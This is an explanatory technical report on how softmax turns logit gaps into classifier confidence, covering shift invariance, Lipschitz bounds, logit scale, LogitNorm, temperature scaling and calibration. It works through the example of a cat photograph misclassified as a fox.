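# How softmax turns small logit gaps into confident predictions, and how to explain the misclassifications that result

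## Logits, softmax and a misclassified image

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or fox. Most classifiers today are neural networks that compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class and choose the class with the highest logit. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and people usually treat the probability of the chosen class as the model's confidence. Some mistakes come with high confidence even though the logits of the wrong class and the right class look close together. Explaining such a mistake requires knowing what logits and probabilities mean and how softmax converts one into the other.

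### From image to logits

A neural network processes an image in layers. The first layer works on the pixels and each later layer works on what the previous one produced, until the image has become a list of numbers known as features. The last layer holds, for every class, one weight per feature and one constant, the bias. It scores a class by multiplying each feature by that class's weight, adding up the products and adding the bias:

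z_k = w_k1 · h_1 + w_k2 · h_2 + … + b_k

Here h_1, h_2 and so on are the features and z_k is the logit of class k. A strongly present feature raises the logit if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative.

The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning shows the calculation for a two-by-two-pixel image and three classes (cat, chicken and dog). The features are the four pixels, so each logit is the sum of four products and a bias. In a more realistic but still small example, *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a ResNet-18, a standard network with about 11 million adjustable numbers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. That network reduces each image to 512 features, and its last layer turns them into ten logits using 5,120 weights and ten biases. This last step is simple enough to follow with a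 calculator, but the features are harder to understand because training shapes them, and nobody decides in advance that one should respond to whiskers and another to fur.

The classifier chooses the label with the largest logit. The boundary between two neighbouring classes is therefore where their logits tie, and images on opposite sides of it get different labels. A logit can be any number, such as -3 or 14, and an image's logits need not add up to 1, so they can't be read directly as probabilities.

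### From logits to probabilities

Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, a paper from 1990 with speech recognition in view, stated what a classifier's outputs must satisfy before anyone can treat them as a probability distribution over classes: they must all be positive and they must sum to one. Softmax meets both conditions. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which always gives a positive number, and divides each result by the total:

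p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A larger logit always gives a larger exponential, so softmax keeps the classes in the same order. Someone who only wants the label can skip softmax and pick the class with the largest logit. The name "softmax" reflects Bridle's view of the function as a smooth version of the "winner-take-all" rule, which picks the maximum.

From here on, this report uses an example with invented numbers, in which a classifier with three classes receives a photograph of a cat.

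| Class | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox (predicted) | 14.2 | 1,468,864 | 0.887 |
| Cat (true) | 12.0 | 162,755 | 0.098 |
| Dog | 10.1 | 24,343 | 0.015 |

The model labels the cat a fox, with a probability of almost 89%. The fox's logit is about 18% above the cat's, but its probability is nine times as large.

Many people find this odd at first, probably because they expect logits to behave like votes. If they did, dividing each logit by their total, 36.3, would give 39% for fox, 33% for cat and 28% for dog. Bridle thought plain division could be the better choice when a network's outputs are certain to be positive, particularly when each output already measures how likely the data would be under one class. Logits, however, can be negative. They are also sums, and the exponential suits sums because it turns addition into multiplication, so whatever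 a feature adds to a logit multiplies that logit's exponential by a corresponding factor.

Softmax is also used in training. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for each training image is minus the logarithm of the probability softmax gives the labelled class. The loss therefore depends on the logits through the probabilities, and it is larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. In the textbook's example, the logits are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, and softmax gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. If the image shows a chicken, the loss is 0.37, and if it shows a dog, the loss is 2.30. The misclassified cat would have had a loss of 2.32 if it had been a training image.

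### Only differences between logits count

Add the same number c to every logit. Each exponential exp(z_i + c) equals exp(c) · exp(z_i), so the factor exp(c) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels:

exp(z_i + c) / Σ_j exp(z_j + c) = exp(c) · exp(z_i) / (exp(c) · Σ_j exp(z_j)) = p_i

Subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, a property called shift invariance. Subtracting 12 from each logit in the example gives 2.2 for fox, 0 for cat and −1.9 for dog. The exponentials are 9.03, 1 and 0.15, which sum to 10.17, so the probabilities are still 0.887, 0.098 and 0.015. Software uses this property when it subtracts the largest logit from all of them before exponentiating, because the exponential of a large logit can exceed what the computer can store.

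Shift invariance also means that the 18% is not meaningful, because the percentage depends on where the zero point lies. If we add 100 to every logit, the fox leads by 114.2 to 112.0, which is 2%. If we shift the logits so that the cat's is zero, the percentage is undefined. The model behaves the same in all three versions, and the fox's lead is 2.2 under any shift.

Conversely, two sets of logits give identical probabilities only if they differ by the same constant for every logit, so the probabilities determine the logits except for a common shift. *AutoTool* (2025), a paper about how AI agents choose their tools, includes a short proof of this.

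This is useful to anyone who works with a commercial system that reports probabilities and hides its logits. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point out that the logarithms of the probabilities can stand in for the missing logits when one wants to rescale a model's confidence. For the cat photograph those logarithms are −0.12 for fox, −2.32 for cat and −4.22 for dog. Every one of them is the original logit minus 14.32, and the fox still leads the cat by 2.2. (Heavy rounding can spoil this in practice. A system that reports 1.00 and 0.00 has thrown the information away.)

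### A logit gap is a log-odds

The second fact concerns two classes at a time. Divide the probability of class a by the probability of class b. Both have the same denominator, which drops out:

p_a / p_b = exp(z_a) / exp(z_b) = exp(z_a − z_b)

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

log(p_a / p_b) = z_a − z_b

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a against b, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and it equals the logit gap on the right. For fox against cat the gap is 14.2 − 12.0 = 2.2, and exp(2.2) is 9.03, which gives the ninefold ratio. In the textbook, the chicken logit is 1.2 higher than the cat logit, so chicken is exp(1.2), or about 3.3, times as probable as cat. The identity holds for a gap of any size, but how fast the ratio grows as the gap widens matters a good deal for reading confidence.

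The formula includes only the two classes being compared. Suppose the dog's logit rose from 10.1 to 13.0 while the other two stayed the same. The probability of fox would fall from 0.887 to 0.708 and that of cat from 0.098 to 0.078, because the dog would take a larger share of the total. Fox would still be nine times as probable as cat. The gap between the fox and cat logits depends only on those two classes, even though the probability of fox depends on every class. Since each logit is a weighted sum of the same features, the gap is also a weighted sum, in which each feature's weight is the difference between its weights for fox and cat.

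The word "logit" can cause confusion because it has a different meaning in statistics, where the logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of an event against everything else. For the fox, that is log(0.887 / 0.113), or about 2.06, which differs from both the network's logit of 14.2 and the logit gap of 2.2. With only two classes, "everything else" is the other class, so the statistical logit equals the logit gap, and the machine-learning term comes from this case.

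Dive into Deep Learning defines the "margin" as the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, so errors have a negative margin. The cat photograph has a margin of −2.2. From here on, unless stated otherwise, "logit gap" means the predicted class's logit minus the true class's logit, which is positive for an error.

### Confidence, misclassification and attribution

Confidence means the softmax probability of the predicted class, 0.887 in the example. A misclassification is an image whose predicted class differs from its true class, which in practice is the class a person assigned to it or its label in a dataset. The model computes confidence from the logits alone, in the same way whether its prediction is right or wrong.

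Softmax confidence does carry some information about errors. The network that Gogulapati trained misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. When one wrong and one right prediction were picked at random, the wrong one had the lower confidence about 92% of the time. Gogulapati also tried a rule that accepted a prediction only when its entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities spread over the classes, was low. When the rule was set using 1,000 labelled images and a target of at most 5% errors, it accepted 84.82% of the test images, and 2.05% of those were wrong. It therefore let through about 174 misclassified images, roughly a quarter of all the errors. These figures come from one network trained once on one dataset, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is elsewhere.

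A confidence of 0.887 may not mean an 88.7% chance of being right. Mattei and Loureiro describe overconfidence in neural-network classifiers as a widely reported problem. A more basic limit is that softmax divides a total of one among the listed classes, assuming that exactly one of them applies. Given a photograph of a teapot, the classifier would still produce probabilities for fox, cat and dog that sum to one.

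Ordinary photographs can also fit the assumption poorly. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) examined an image whose correct label was tiger cat but which a network classified as a boxer, the dog breed. They traced the error to a conflict between the lower half of the image, which contained evidence for tiger cat, and the upper half, where something activated the network's features for boxer.

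Their account is an example of attribution, which divides one output number into contributions from the inputs or from internal parts of the model. The result is often a heatmap laid over the image to show how much each region contributed. Kim and colleagues define a pixel's attribution relative to a single number that the network computes, so someone has to choose that number. For the misread cat, it could be the fox's logit of 14.2, its probability of 0.887 or the logit gap of 2.2, and the three do not lead to the same explanation.

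Softmax's shift invariance is one reason to explain the gap between logits rather than a single logit. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) shows, for one family of heatmaps, that a map made from a single logit can change arbitrarily while every predicted probability stays the same, whereas a map that compares two classes cannot.

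Explaining the fox prediction therefore requires answering two questions. The first is how close the model came to predicting cat, since the logits (12.0 for cat and 14.2 for fox) look close but the probabilities (0.098 and 0.887) look far apart. The second is what in the photograph or the model caused the fox prediction.

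## How a gap that looks small becomes a confident output

Leaving the dog out of the cat photograph makes the step from logits to confidence easier to follow. With only fox and cat, the probability of fox is exp(14.2) / (exp(14.2) + exp(12.0)). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(14.2) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(−2.2)), where the two logits have disappeared and only their gap remains. For any two classes, the leading one has the probability

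p = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

where the gap is the leader's logit minus the other's. This S-shaped function is the sigmoid. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) makes the same reduction for a pair of similarity scores: only the distance between them matters. For the photograph the formula gives 90.0%, and the dog's small share of the total brings that down to the 88.7% that the classifier reported.

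| Logit gap | Ratio of the two probabilities | Probability of the leading class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% |
| 4.6 | 99.5 | 99.0% |

Solving the formula for the gap gives log(p / (1 − p)), so a probability of 90% requires a gap of 2.2, 99% requires 4.6 and 99.9% requires 6.9. Beyond 99%, each additional 9 in the probability requires the gap to grow by about 2.3.

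With two classes and almost equal logits, softmax gives each class a probability near one half, as the first row shows. This contradicts a common account of confident errors, in which softmax turns a near-tie into 90% against 10%. For a given gap, the leading class's probability is highest with two classes, because every further class adds a positive term to the denominator. A classifier that reports 90% must therefore have put the predicted class's logit at least 2.2 above every other logit, however many classes there are.

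A gap that is small relative to the logits can still produce a confident output. With two classes, logits of 102.2 and 100 differ by about 2% and give the class with the larger logit a probability of 90%, while logits of 0.142 and 0.120 differ by 18% and give it a probability of only 50.5%.

### Does softmax amplify small differences?

Softmax shrinks differences if we measure how far the probability moves as the gap grows. The slope of the two-class formula is p · (1 − p), which is largest at a tie, where it equals 0.25, so no single unit of gap can add more than 25 percentage points. Going from a gap of 0 to a gap of 1 adds 23 points, the next unit adds 15, and the one after that adds 7.

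The same holds for any number of classes. Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/2, while many earlier papers had assumed 1. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, so two softmax inputs that lie a distance of 1 apart can never have outputs more than 0.5 apart.

The proof starts by raising one logit by a tiny amount ε. The probability of that class, p_i, rises by p_i · (1 − p_i) · ε, and the other probabilities together fall by the same amount because the total stays at one. The sizes of these changes add up to 2 · p_i · (1 − p_i) · ε, which reaches its maximum of ε/2 when p_i is one half. This proves the bound when distance means the sum of all the changes. By symmetry the bound also holds when distance means the largest single change, and Nair used a standard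 inequality to extend it to the measures in between, including ordinary straight-line distance.

The figures of 1/4 and 1/2 are compatible. Suppose fox and cat are tied, and then the fox's logit rises by 0.1 while the cat's falls by 0.1. The gap changes by 0.2, and the fox's probability rises by about 0.05, which is a quarter of the change in the gap and half of the change in each logit. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a survey that corrects several published constants, also derives 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax.

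Nair also measured the stretching on real logits. He took the outputs of a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, for 25,000 images, nudged the logits in random directions and recorded the largest ratio of output change to input change. The ratio stayed well below 1/2 on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images. Random nudges probably understate the worst case when there are a hundred or a thousand logits, so the proof is stronger evidence for the ceiling than these measurements are. Nair also showed that the ceiling is not an overestimate by finding a nudge that gave a ratio of 0.49999995 when two logits were tied and eight others were 20 below them.

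Two classes' probabilities can't differ by more than half the gap between their logits, because swapping the logits changes each by the size of the gap and swaps the probabilities. If the fox's logit had been 0.1 higher than the cat's, their probabilities would have differed by at most 0.05.

Each additional unit of gap between two logits multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 2.72. People who say that softmax amplifies differences usually mean this exponential growth, and in that sense they are right. But when the gaps are small, softmax can flatten differences instead. For example, dividing the cat photograph's three logits by 100 gives 0.142, 0.120 and 0.101. Dividing each of these by their total would still give 39%, 33% and 28%, while softmax gives 34.0%, 33.3% and 32.7%.

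### When there are many classes

Suppose a classifier has K classes, one of them leads, and the other K − 1 are tied behind it by the same gap. Each of them adds exp(−gap) to the denominator, so the leader's probability is

p = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−gap))

| Number of classes | Gap of 2 | Gap of 5 | Gap of 9.1 | Gap needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 45.1% | 94.3% | 99.9% | 4.4 |
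| 100 | 6.9% | 60.0% | 98.9% | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 12.9% | 90.0% | 9.1 |

A gap of 2 between the top logit and each of the others looks decisive with two classes, but with a thousand it gives the top class a probability of only 0.7%. But the gap needed for a given confidence grows slowly, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in the number of classes.

The losing classes are rarely tied in practice. Usually a few resemble the image and the rest trail far behind. The general formula has a separate term for each loser:

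p = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap_1) + exp(−gap_2) + …)

The top class's confidence depends mostly on whichever adds more to this sum, the runner-up or all the other classes combined. Suppose an imaginary classifier has 1,000 classes, and fox again leads cat by 2.2 on the cat photograph, so the cat's term is 0.111. If the other 998 classes all trail fox by 12, their terms add up to 0.006, and fox gets 89.5%, almost what it would get against cat alone. If they all trail by 6, their terms add up to 2.47, and fox gets 27.9% and cat 3.1%.

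The fox is still nine times as probable as the cat in both cases, and the cat came no closer to winning in the second. A model can therefore have low confidence in a wrong prediction even when the true class was not close to winning. The logit gap between the predicted and true classes is a better measure of how close it came, because the other classes don't affect it. As a rough guide, 998 other classes with equal logits together have the same probability as the runner-up when each of their logits is 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 998) below the runner-up's.

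Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *softmax is not enough (for sharp out-of-distribution)*, proved that when all logits stay within a fixed range, every softmax probability shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows. With a range of 5, no item out of 1,000 can get more than 15%. They were studying attention, a part of many neural networks that uses softmax to distribute weight over a varying number of inputs. They trained a small model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, and it put nearly all its weight on the right item. As they gave it larger sets, the weight spread out towards an even distribution.

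An ordinary image classifier has a fixed number of classes, so training can widen the logit gaps until they are large enough to produce a confident output over that many classes. If a network with 1,000 classes often gives its top class a probability of 90% or more, the top logit in those cases must be about 9 above most of the others, or much further above most of them and closer to a few.

### How the scale of the logits sets the confidence

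Multiplying every logit by the same positive number multiplies the gaps between them by that number but keeps the classes in the same order. For the cat photograph, the original logits give fox a probability of 88.7%. Halving them lowers it to 68.4%, and doubling them raises it to 98.8%. The mistake and the relative evidence are the same in all three cases, and only the logit scale, the overall size of the logits, differs.

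The scale of the logits can differ between versions of the same picture. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) multiplies an ImageNet photograph by 0.7 and by 1.3, then feeds both versions and the original to VGG-16, an older image classifier. The confidence was 87.9% for the dimmed version, 92.5% for the original and 96.9% for the brightened one. The paper attributes this to most layers passing a multiplication on to the next layer, so that larger pixel values produce larger logits. This can only be approximately true, since the biases inside the network don't grow with the image, and one photograph is not much evidence. Still, it is hard to see why the brighter version should contain better evidence about what the photograph shows.

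The role of the scale is especially easy to see in models that compare images with text, because their scale is a separate number that anyone can look up. The best known of these models is CLIP, which was trained to predict which caption goes with which image (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). To classify a picture with CLIP, one puts each class name into a short text template (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models*). The model turns the picture and each text into a list of numbers. The score of a class is the cosine similarity between the picture's list and the text's list, which measures how nearly the two point in the same direction.

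Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so two of them differ by at most 2. Softmax applied directly to such scores can therefore give a class a probability of at most 88% with two classes, and at most 0.7% with 1,000. Real similarities are much closer together. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives typical values of around 0.3 for a picture and a matching text, and 0.1 when they don't match.

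For this reason, as *UniCLIP* (2022) explains, CLIP divides the similarities by a temperature to extend their range before softmax. The temperature is positive, and a value below 1 enlarges the gaps. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the temperature as controlling the sharpness of softmax. The original CLIP's temperature started at 0.07 and had a clipping value of 0.01, according to *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023). Dividing by 0.01 multiplies the gaps by 100.

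| Two similarities | No scaling | Temperature 0.07 (about ×14) | Temperature 0.01 (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 and 0.25 | 50.5% | 57.1% | 88.1% |
| 0.30 and 0.10 | 55.0% | 94.6% | above 99.99% |

In the first row, raw scores of 0.27 and 0.25 produce a reported probability of 88% because the scores are multiplied by 100 before softmax, which turns a gap of 0.02 into a gap of 2. People blame softmax for cases like this, but it treats that gap like any other gap of 2. Nair's result also covers this multiplication: if softmax first multiplies its inputs by λ, the Lipschitz constant becomes λ/2. At a multiplier of 100 the limit is 50, and the full calculation does amplify differences between the raw similarities.

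A similarity difference of 0.02 may be substantial for a model of this kind, so we can't conclude that 50.5% is the right figure for that pair and 88% is too high. The similarities are close together partly because the model was trained with a small temperature. The 2023 CLIP study compared models trained at several temperatures, using batches of 64 from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs. It measured how far the similarity between an image and its own caption exceeded the similarities of mismatched pairs, and this margin shrank as the temperature fell. That makes sense because at a multiplier of 100, a margin of 0.05 already becomes a logit gap of 5, which gives 99.3% against a single rival, and training gains little by widening it further. Whether 88% is the right confidence depends on how often such predictions are correct, which can't be calculated from the softmax formula.

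### Why training enlarges the scale

In an ordinary classifier, the scale of the logits depends on the magnitudes of the weights and features, not on a separate multiplier. Training with cross-entropy loss tends to increase this scale.

In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) explained this by splitting an image's logit vector into a direction and a length. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared logits. The direction determines which class wins. Lengthening the vector without changing its direction multiplies all the logits by the same number, so the winner stays the same and its confidence rises.

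The cat, chicken and dog example from Dive into Deep Learning, with logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3, shows how lengthening the logit vector changes the loss.

| Logits multiplied by | Probability of chicken | Loss if the image shows a chicken | Loss if the image shows a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.9% | 0.37 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 89.8% | 0.11 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 97.0% | 0.03 | 5.7 |

If the image shows a chicken, the classifier's prediction is already correct in the first row. Scaling up the logits still lowers the loss, so training adjusts the weights to make them larger, even though the predicted label stays the same. If the image shows a dog, scaling up the logits raises the loss, so training on that image reduces their scale.

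Early in training, a network makes many mistakes, and the two pressures partly cancel. Later, it classifies most of its training images correctly, and larger logits then lower the loss on nearly every image. The pressure towards larger logits never quite disappears. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (Hui, Belkin and Wright, 2023) points out that cross-entropy reaches its minimum only as the true class's logit goes to infinity while the others stay finite or fall. In practice, the logits stop growing because training ends and because most training recipes include weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero.

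The network uses the same weights for every image, so training that enlarges the logits for correctly classified images also enlarges them for images the network gets wrong. The network can therefore be confident in its errors. Wei and colleagues tracked the average length of the logit vector during training on CIFAR-10. It rose for both CIFAR-10 images and images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers that belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. At the end of training, the averages were 12.80 for CIFAR-10 and 10.91 for SVHN.

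The length of the logit vector is a slightly imperfect measure of scale, because adding 100 to every logit makes the vector much longer but, by shift invariance, changes no probability. Multiplying the logits by a number greater than 1 increases both the length and the gaps, and the argument about training depends only on this case.

The scale of the logits depends partly on the image. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* that the norm of an image's logit vector is roughly proportional to the norm of its feature vector. They checked this on two sizes of ResNet and four datasets, and the last layer's biases made only a marginal difference. An image that activates the features strongly therefore tends to get large logits and, other things being equal, a confident prediction.

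### Training with the length held fixed

If growing logits cause the problem, one remedy is to prevent the network from reducing its loss by making the logit vector longer. LogitNorm, introduced by Wei and colleagues in 2022, does this during training by dividing each image's logit vector by its length and then by a small constant τ before computing the cross-entropy loss. Every vector then has length 1/τ, so the network can reduce the loss only by improving the vector's direction.

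The constant τ is necessary for the same reason as CLIP's temperature. Wei and colleagues calculated that with ten classes and τ equal to 1, the loss could never drop below about 0.80, which corresponds to a confidence of 45% (the entry for ten classes and a gap of 2 in the table above). For CIFAR-10 they set τ to 0.04, which gives the logits a length of 25.

Their main experiment tested whether confidence could separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They trained a 40-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, five times with ordinary cross-entropy and five times with LogitNorm. They then set the confidence threshold so that 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images passed, and counted how many images from six other collections also passed. On average, 49.5% of the unfamiliar images passed with cross-entropy and 15.7% with LogitNorm. For the house numbers alone, the share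 fell from 50.3% to 8.0%, which is the 42-point improvement reported in the paper's abstract. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gain was smaller, from 79.8% to 58.5%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was nearly the same, at 94.75% with cross-entropy and 94.69% with LogitNorm.

These results support the claim that logit length inflates confidence, but they don't show that short logits are enough to screen out unfamiliar images. Wei and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for long logits to the ordinary loss. The average lengths fell to 1.90 for CIFAR-10 images and 1.74 for house numbers, but 57.6% of the unfamiliar images were still accepted as familiar, more than with no penalty. LogitNorm's raw logits, before any division, had average lengths of 1.48 and 0.49. LogitNorm apparently helped because it made the logits much shorter for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, whereas the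 penalty left both at similar lengths.

LogitNorm also raised the calibration error of the raw outputs, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 3.2 to 67.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10. With ten classes and a logit vector of length 1.48, the largest possible lead over nine tied rivals is 1.56, which the many-class formula converts to a confidence of 35%. The network is right about 95% of the time, so a limit of 35% on a typical image makes it badly underconfident. The logits already contained the information needed for better calibration, but at the wrong scale. After Wei and colleagues rescaled them all by one fitted temperature, the error fell to 0.41 points, compared with 0.66 for the cross-entropy network after the same treatment.

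Hui and colleagues tried a milder restraint, a loss called squentropy that adds the average square of the wrong classes' logits to cross-entropy. The added term pulls those logits towards zero but does not restrict the true class's logit, so the formula for tied losers applies almost directly. They reported lower calibration error than with cross-entropy or squared loss alone in 26 of 32 tasks. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, it fell from 17.9 to 10.9 points. On ImageNet, calibration error fell from 6.7 to 6.3 for a ResNet-50 but rose from 5.6 to 6.8 for an EfficientNet, another image classifier.

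Ding and colleagues, who later proposed a successor to LogitNorm, trained ResNet-18 networks and found that LogitNorm lowered accuracy on all three datasets they tried, including CIFAR-10 (from 95.1% to 94.3%) and CIFAR-100 (from 77.3% to 76.3%). It also squeezed the features into a few dominant directions, which may discard information that distinguishes one image from another. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet task, LogitNorm still helped with clearly foreign images, cutting the share wrongly accepted as familiar from 51.5% to 31.3%. With unfamiliar images that resembled the training classes, it did slightly worse than cross-entropy, accepting 68.6% against 65.7%. This second result is more relevant to misclassifications, since a cat that looks like a fox is much closer to these images than to a house number.

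Ding and colleagues' own method, ELogitNorm, replaces the length with the average distance between an image's features and the boundaries that separate the predicted class from the others. On CIFAR-10, it was not the best calibrated under every way of scaling the logits, although they describe it that way. With raw logits, the calibration error was 3.3 points for the cross-entropy network, 58.7 for LogitNorm and 26.7 for ELogitNorm. Each network did best with the scaling it had trained with. LogitNorm's error fell to 4.1 when they divided its logits by their length and the constant, and ELogitNorm's fell to 1.8 when they divided by the distance. The same logit gap of 2.2 can therefore correspond to quite different chances of being correct in three networks with nearly the same accuracy.

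## Judging whether a confident error was a close call

The cat photograph's logit gap of 2.2 does not show by itself whether the cat nearly won, because one network may separate most classes by 1 and another by 15. Four steps, taken in order, give an answer:

1. Record the logit gap between the predicted class and the true class.
2. Divide it by a temperature that corrects for the model's logit scale.
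3. Compare it with the gaps in the model's other predictions.
4. Ask people who have not seen the label whether the image is ambiguous.

The first three steps distinguish a close call, where the true class's logit was only slightly below the top one, from a decisive error, where the gap was large for that model. The fourth step can show that the image has no single right answer.

### Recording the gap

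Many published methods use the top-two margin, the largest logit minus the second largest, because the true class is unknown while the model is in use. Someone investigating a known error knows the true class, and should instead measure the largest logit minus that class's logit.

The top-two margin and the gap to the true class are equal for the cat photograph because the cat came second. Suppose the dog's logit had been 13.9. The top-two margin would have been 0.3, so a small change could have changed the prediction from fox to dog, but the cat would still have trailed the fox by 2.2. The gap to the true class is never smaller than the top-two margin. Both are worth recording, because when the gap is much larger, the close call was between two wrong answers.

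### Correcting for the model's scale

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, of which 80 should be right. To measure how far a model falls short, they sort its predictions into 15 bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

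ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total.

The CIFAR-10 network that Gogulapati trained shows the usual overconfidence. On 1,000 held-out images, its average confidence was 98.1% and its accuracy was 92.4%. The ECE on those images must be at least the difference, 5.7 points, because overconfident and underconfident bins can cancel in the overall averages but not in the ECE. On the 10,000 test images, the ECE was 4.9 points.

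Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every logit by the same number, T. To find T, one runs the classifier on held-out labelled images, stores the logits, and searches for the value that minimizes the average cross-entropy loss of the divided logits. The network's weights do not change, and because T is the only number to adjust, the search takes a fraction of a second.

A two-class example shows why minimizing the loss gives a sensible temperature. Suppose a classifier's winning logit always leads by 2.2, so it always assigns its prediction a probability of 90%, but it is right only 75% of the time. Its loss is lowest when that probability is 75%, which requires a gap of log(0.75 / 0.25), or 1.1. The fitted temperature is therefore 2, because dividing the logits by 2 halves the gap. With real data the gaps vary, and the best temperature is the one at which the average logit of the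 labelled class, taken over all the images, equals the average expected from the model's probabilities.

The temperature T must be fitted on images the network wasn't trained on. If the network classifies every training image correctly, fitting T on those images would push T towards zero and make an overconfident model even more confident.

If the classifier in the running example also needed a temperature of 2, its output for the cat photograph would change as follows.

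| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Logit divided by 2 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox (predicted) | 14.2 | 0.887 | 7.1 | 0.684 |
| Cat (true) | 12.0 | 0.098 | 6.0 | 0.228 |
| Dog | 10.1 | 0.015 | 5.05 | 0.088 |

Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 reduces the gap between fox and cat from 2.2 to 1.1, so fox goes from nine times as probable as cat to three times. The classifier still labels the cat a fox, as it would at any temperature.

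The corrected gap is an estimate even when the ECE is very low, because it depends on the probabilities of the top two classes and the ECE measures calibration only for the first. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues distinguish calibration of the top class from a stricter condition that covers every class's probability. A model can be right in 68.4% of the cases where it gives the top class 68.4%, while its 22.8% for the second class is too high or too low.

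### How much correction models have needed

Guo and colleagues drew attention to the problem by comparing old and new networks on CIFAR-100. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.9 points, and a 110-layer ResNet had 16.5. Fitting a single temperature for each network reduced these to 2.0 and 1.3. Networks that were deeper, wider or trained with little weight decay tended to be worse calibrated, but the comparisons could not establish causes.

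They also tested more flexible corrections. Replacing the single temperature with a full matrix of weights, about 10,000 numbers for 100 classes, overfitted the 5,000 held-out images and raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.5 points. Giving each class its own multiplier produced nearly the same multiplier for every class, so most of the miscalibration in these networks was an error in the overall scale, which step 2 can correct.

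Four years later, Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that the trend had not continued. Some of the newest and most accurate designs, including vision transformers, were among the best calibrated on ImageNet, both before and after temperature scaling. The amount of training data did not explain the difference. Pretraining one ResNet design on 300 million images instead of 1.3 million left its ECE after scaling at about 1.85 points. Minderer and colleagues suspected that the architecture mattered, but they did not isolate the reason.

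Language models can need far larger corrections than these image classifiers did. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, as content moderators. For each item, the model chose option A to flag it or option B to leave it alone. The log of the ratio of the two options' probabilities is a logit gap, so Hu could fit a temperature on half of the items and test it on the rest. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, and they reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

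| Fitted temperature | Confidence at a raw gap of 2.2 | Raw gap needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 90% | 2.2 |
| 2.7 | 69% | 5.9 |
| 9.0 | 56% | 19.8 |

A raw gap of 2.2 is almost a tie for the Llama model, but its temperature of 9.0 partly reflects how badly it did the task. The model was right 53.6% of the time on a set split about evenly between harmful and harmless items, and it flagged 85% of the harmless ones. Its calibrated confidence therefore has to average about 54%. The temperature achieves this by moving the confidence of nearly all its predictions towards one half, but it doesn't correct the model's tendency to flag nearly everything. If we judged by corrected gaps alone, most of its false alarms would look like close calls, including those where the model was more confident than usual. Step 3 guards against this.

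### A separate temperature for each input

Using a single temperature assumes that the same correction suits all of a model's predictions. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method, SMART, that chooses a temperature for each input. A small network with 49 parameters calculates it from the gap between the input's two largest logits. Rescaling the logits by this temperature still cannot change the order of the classes.

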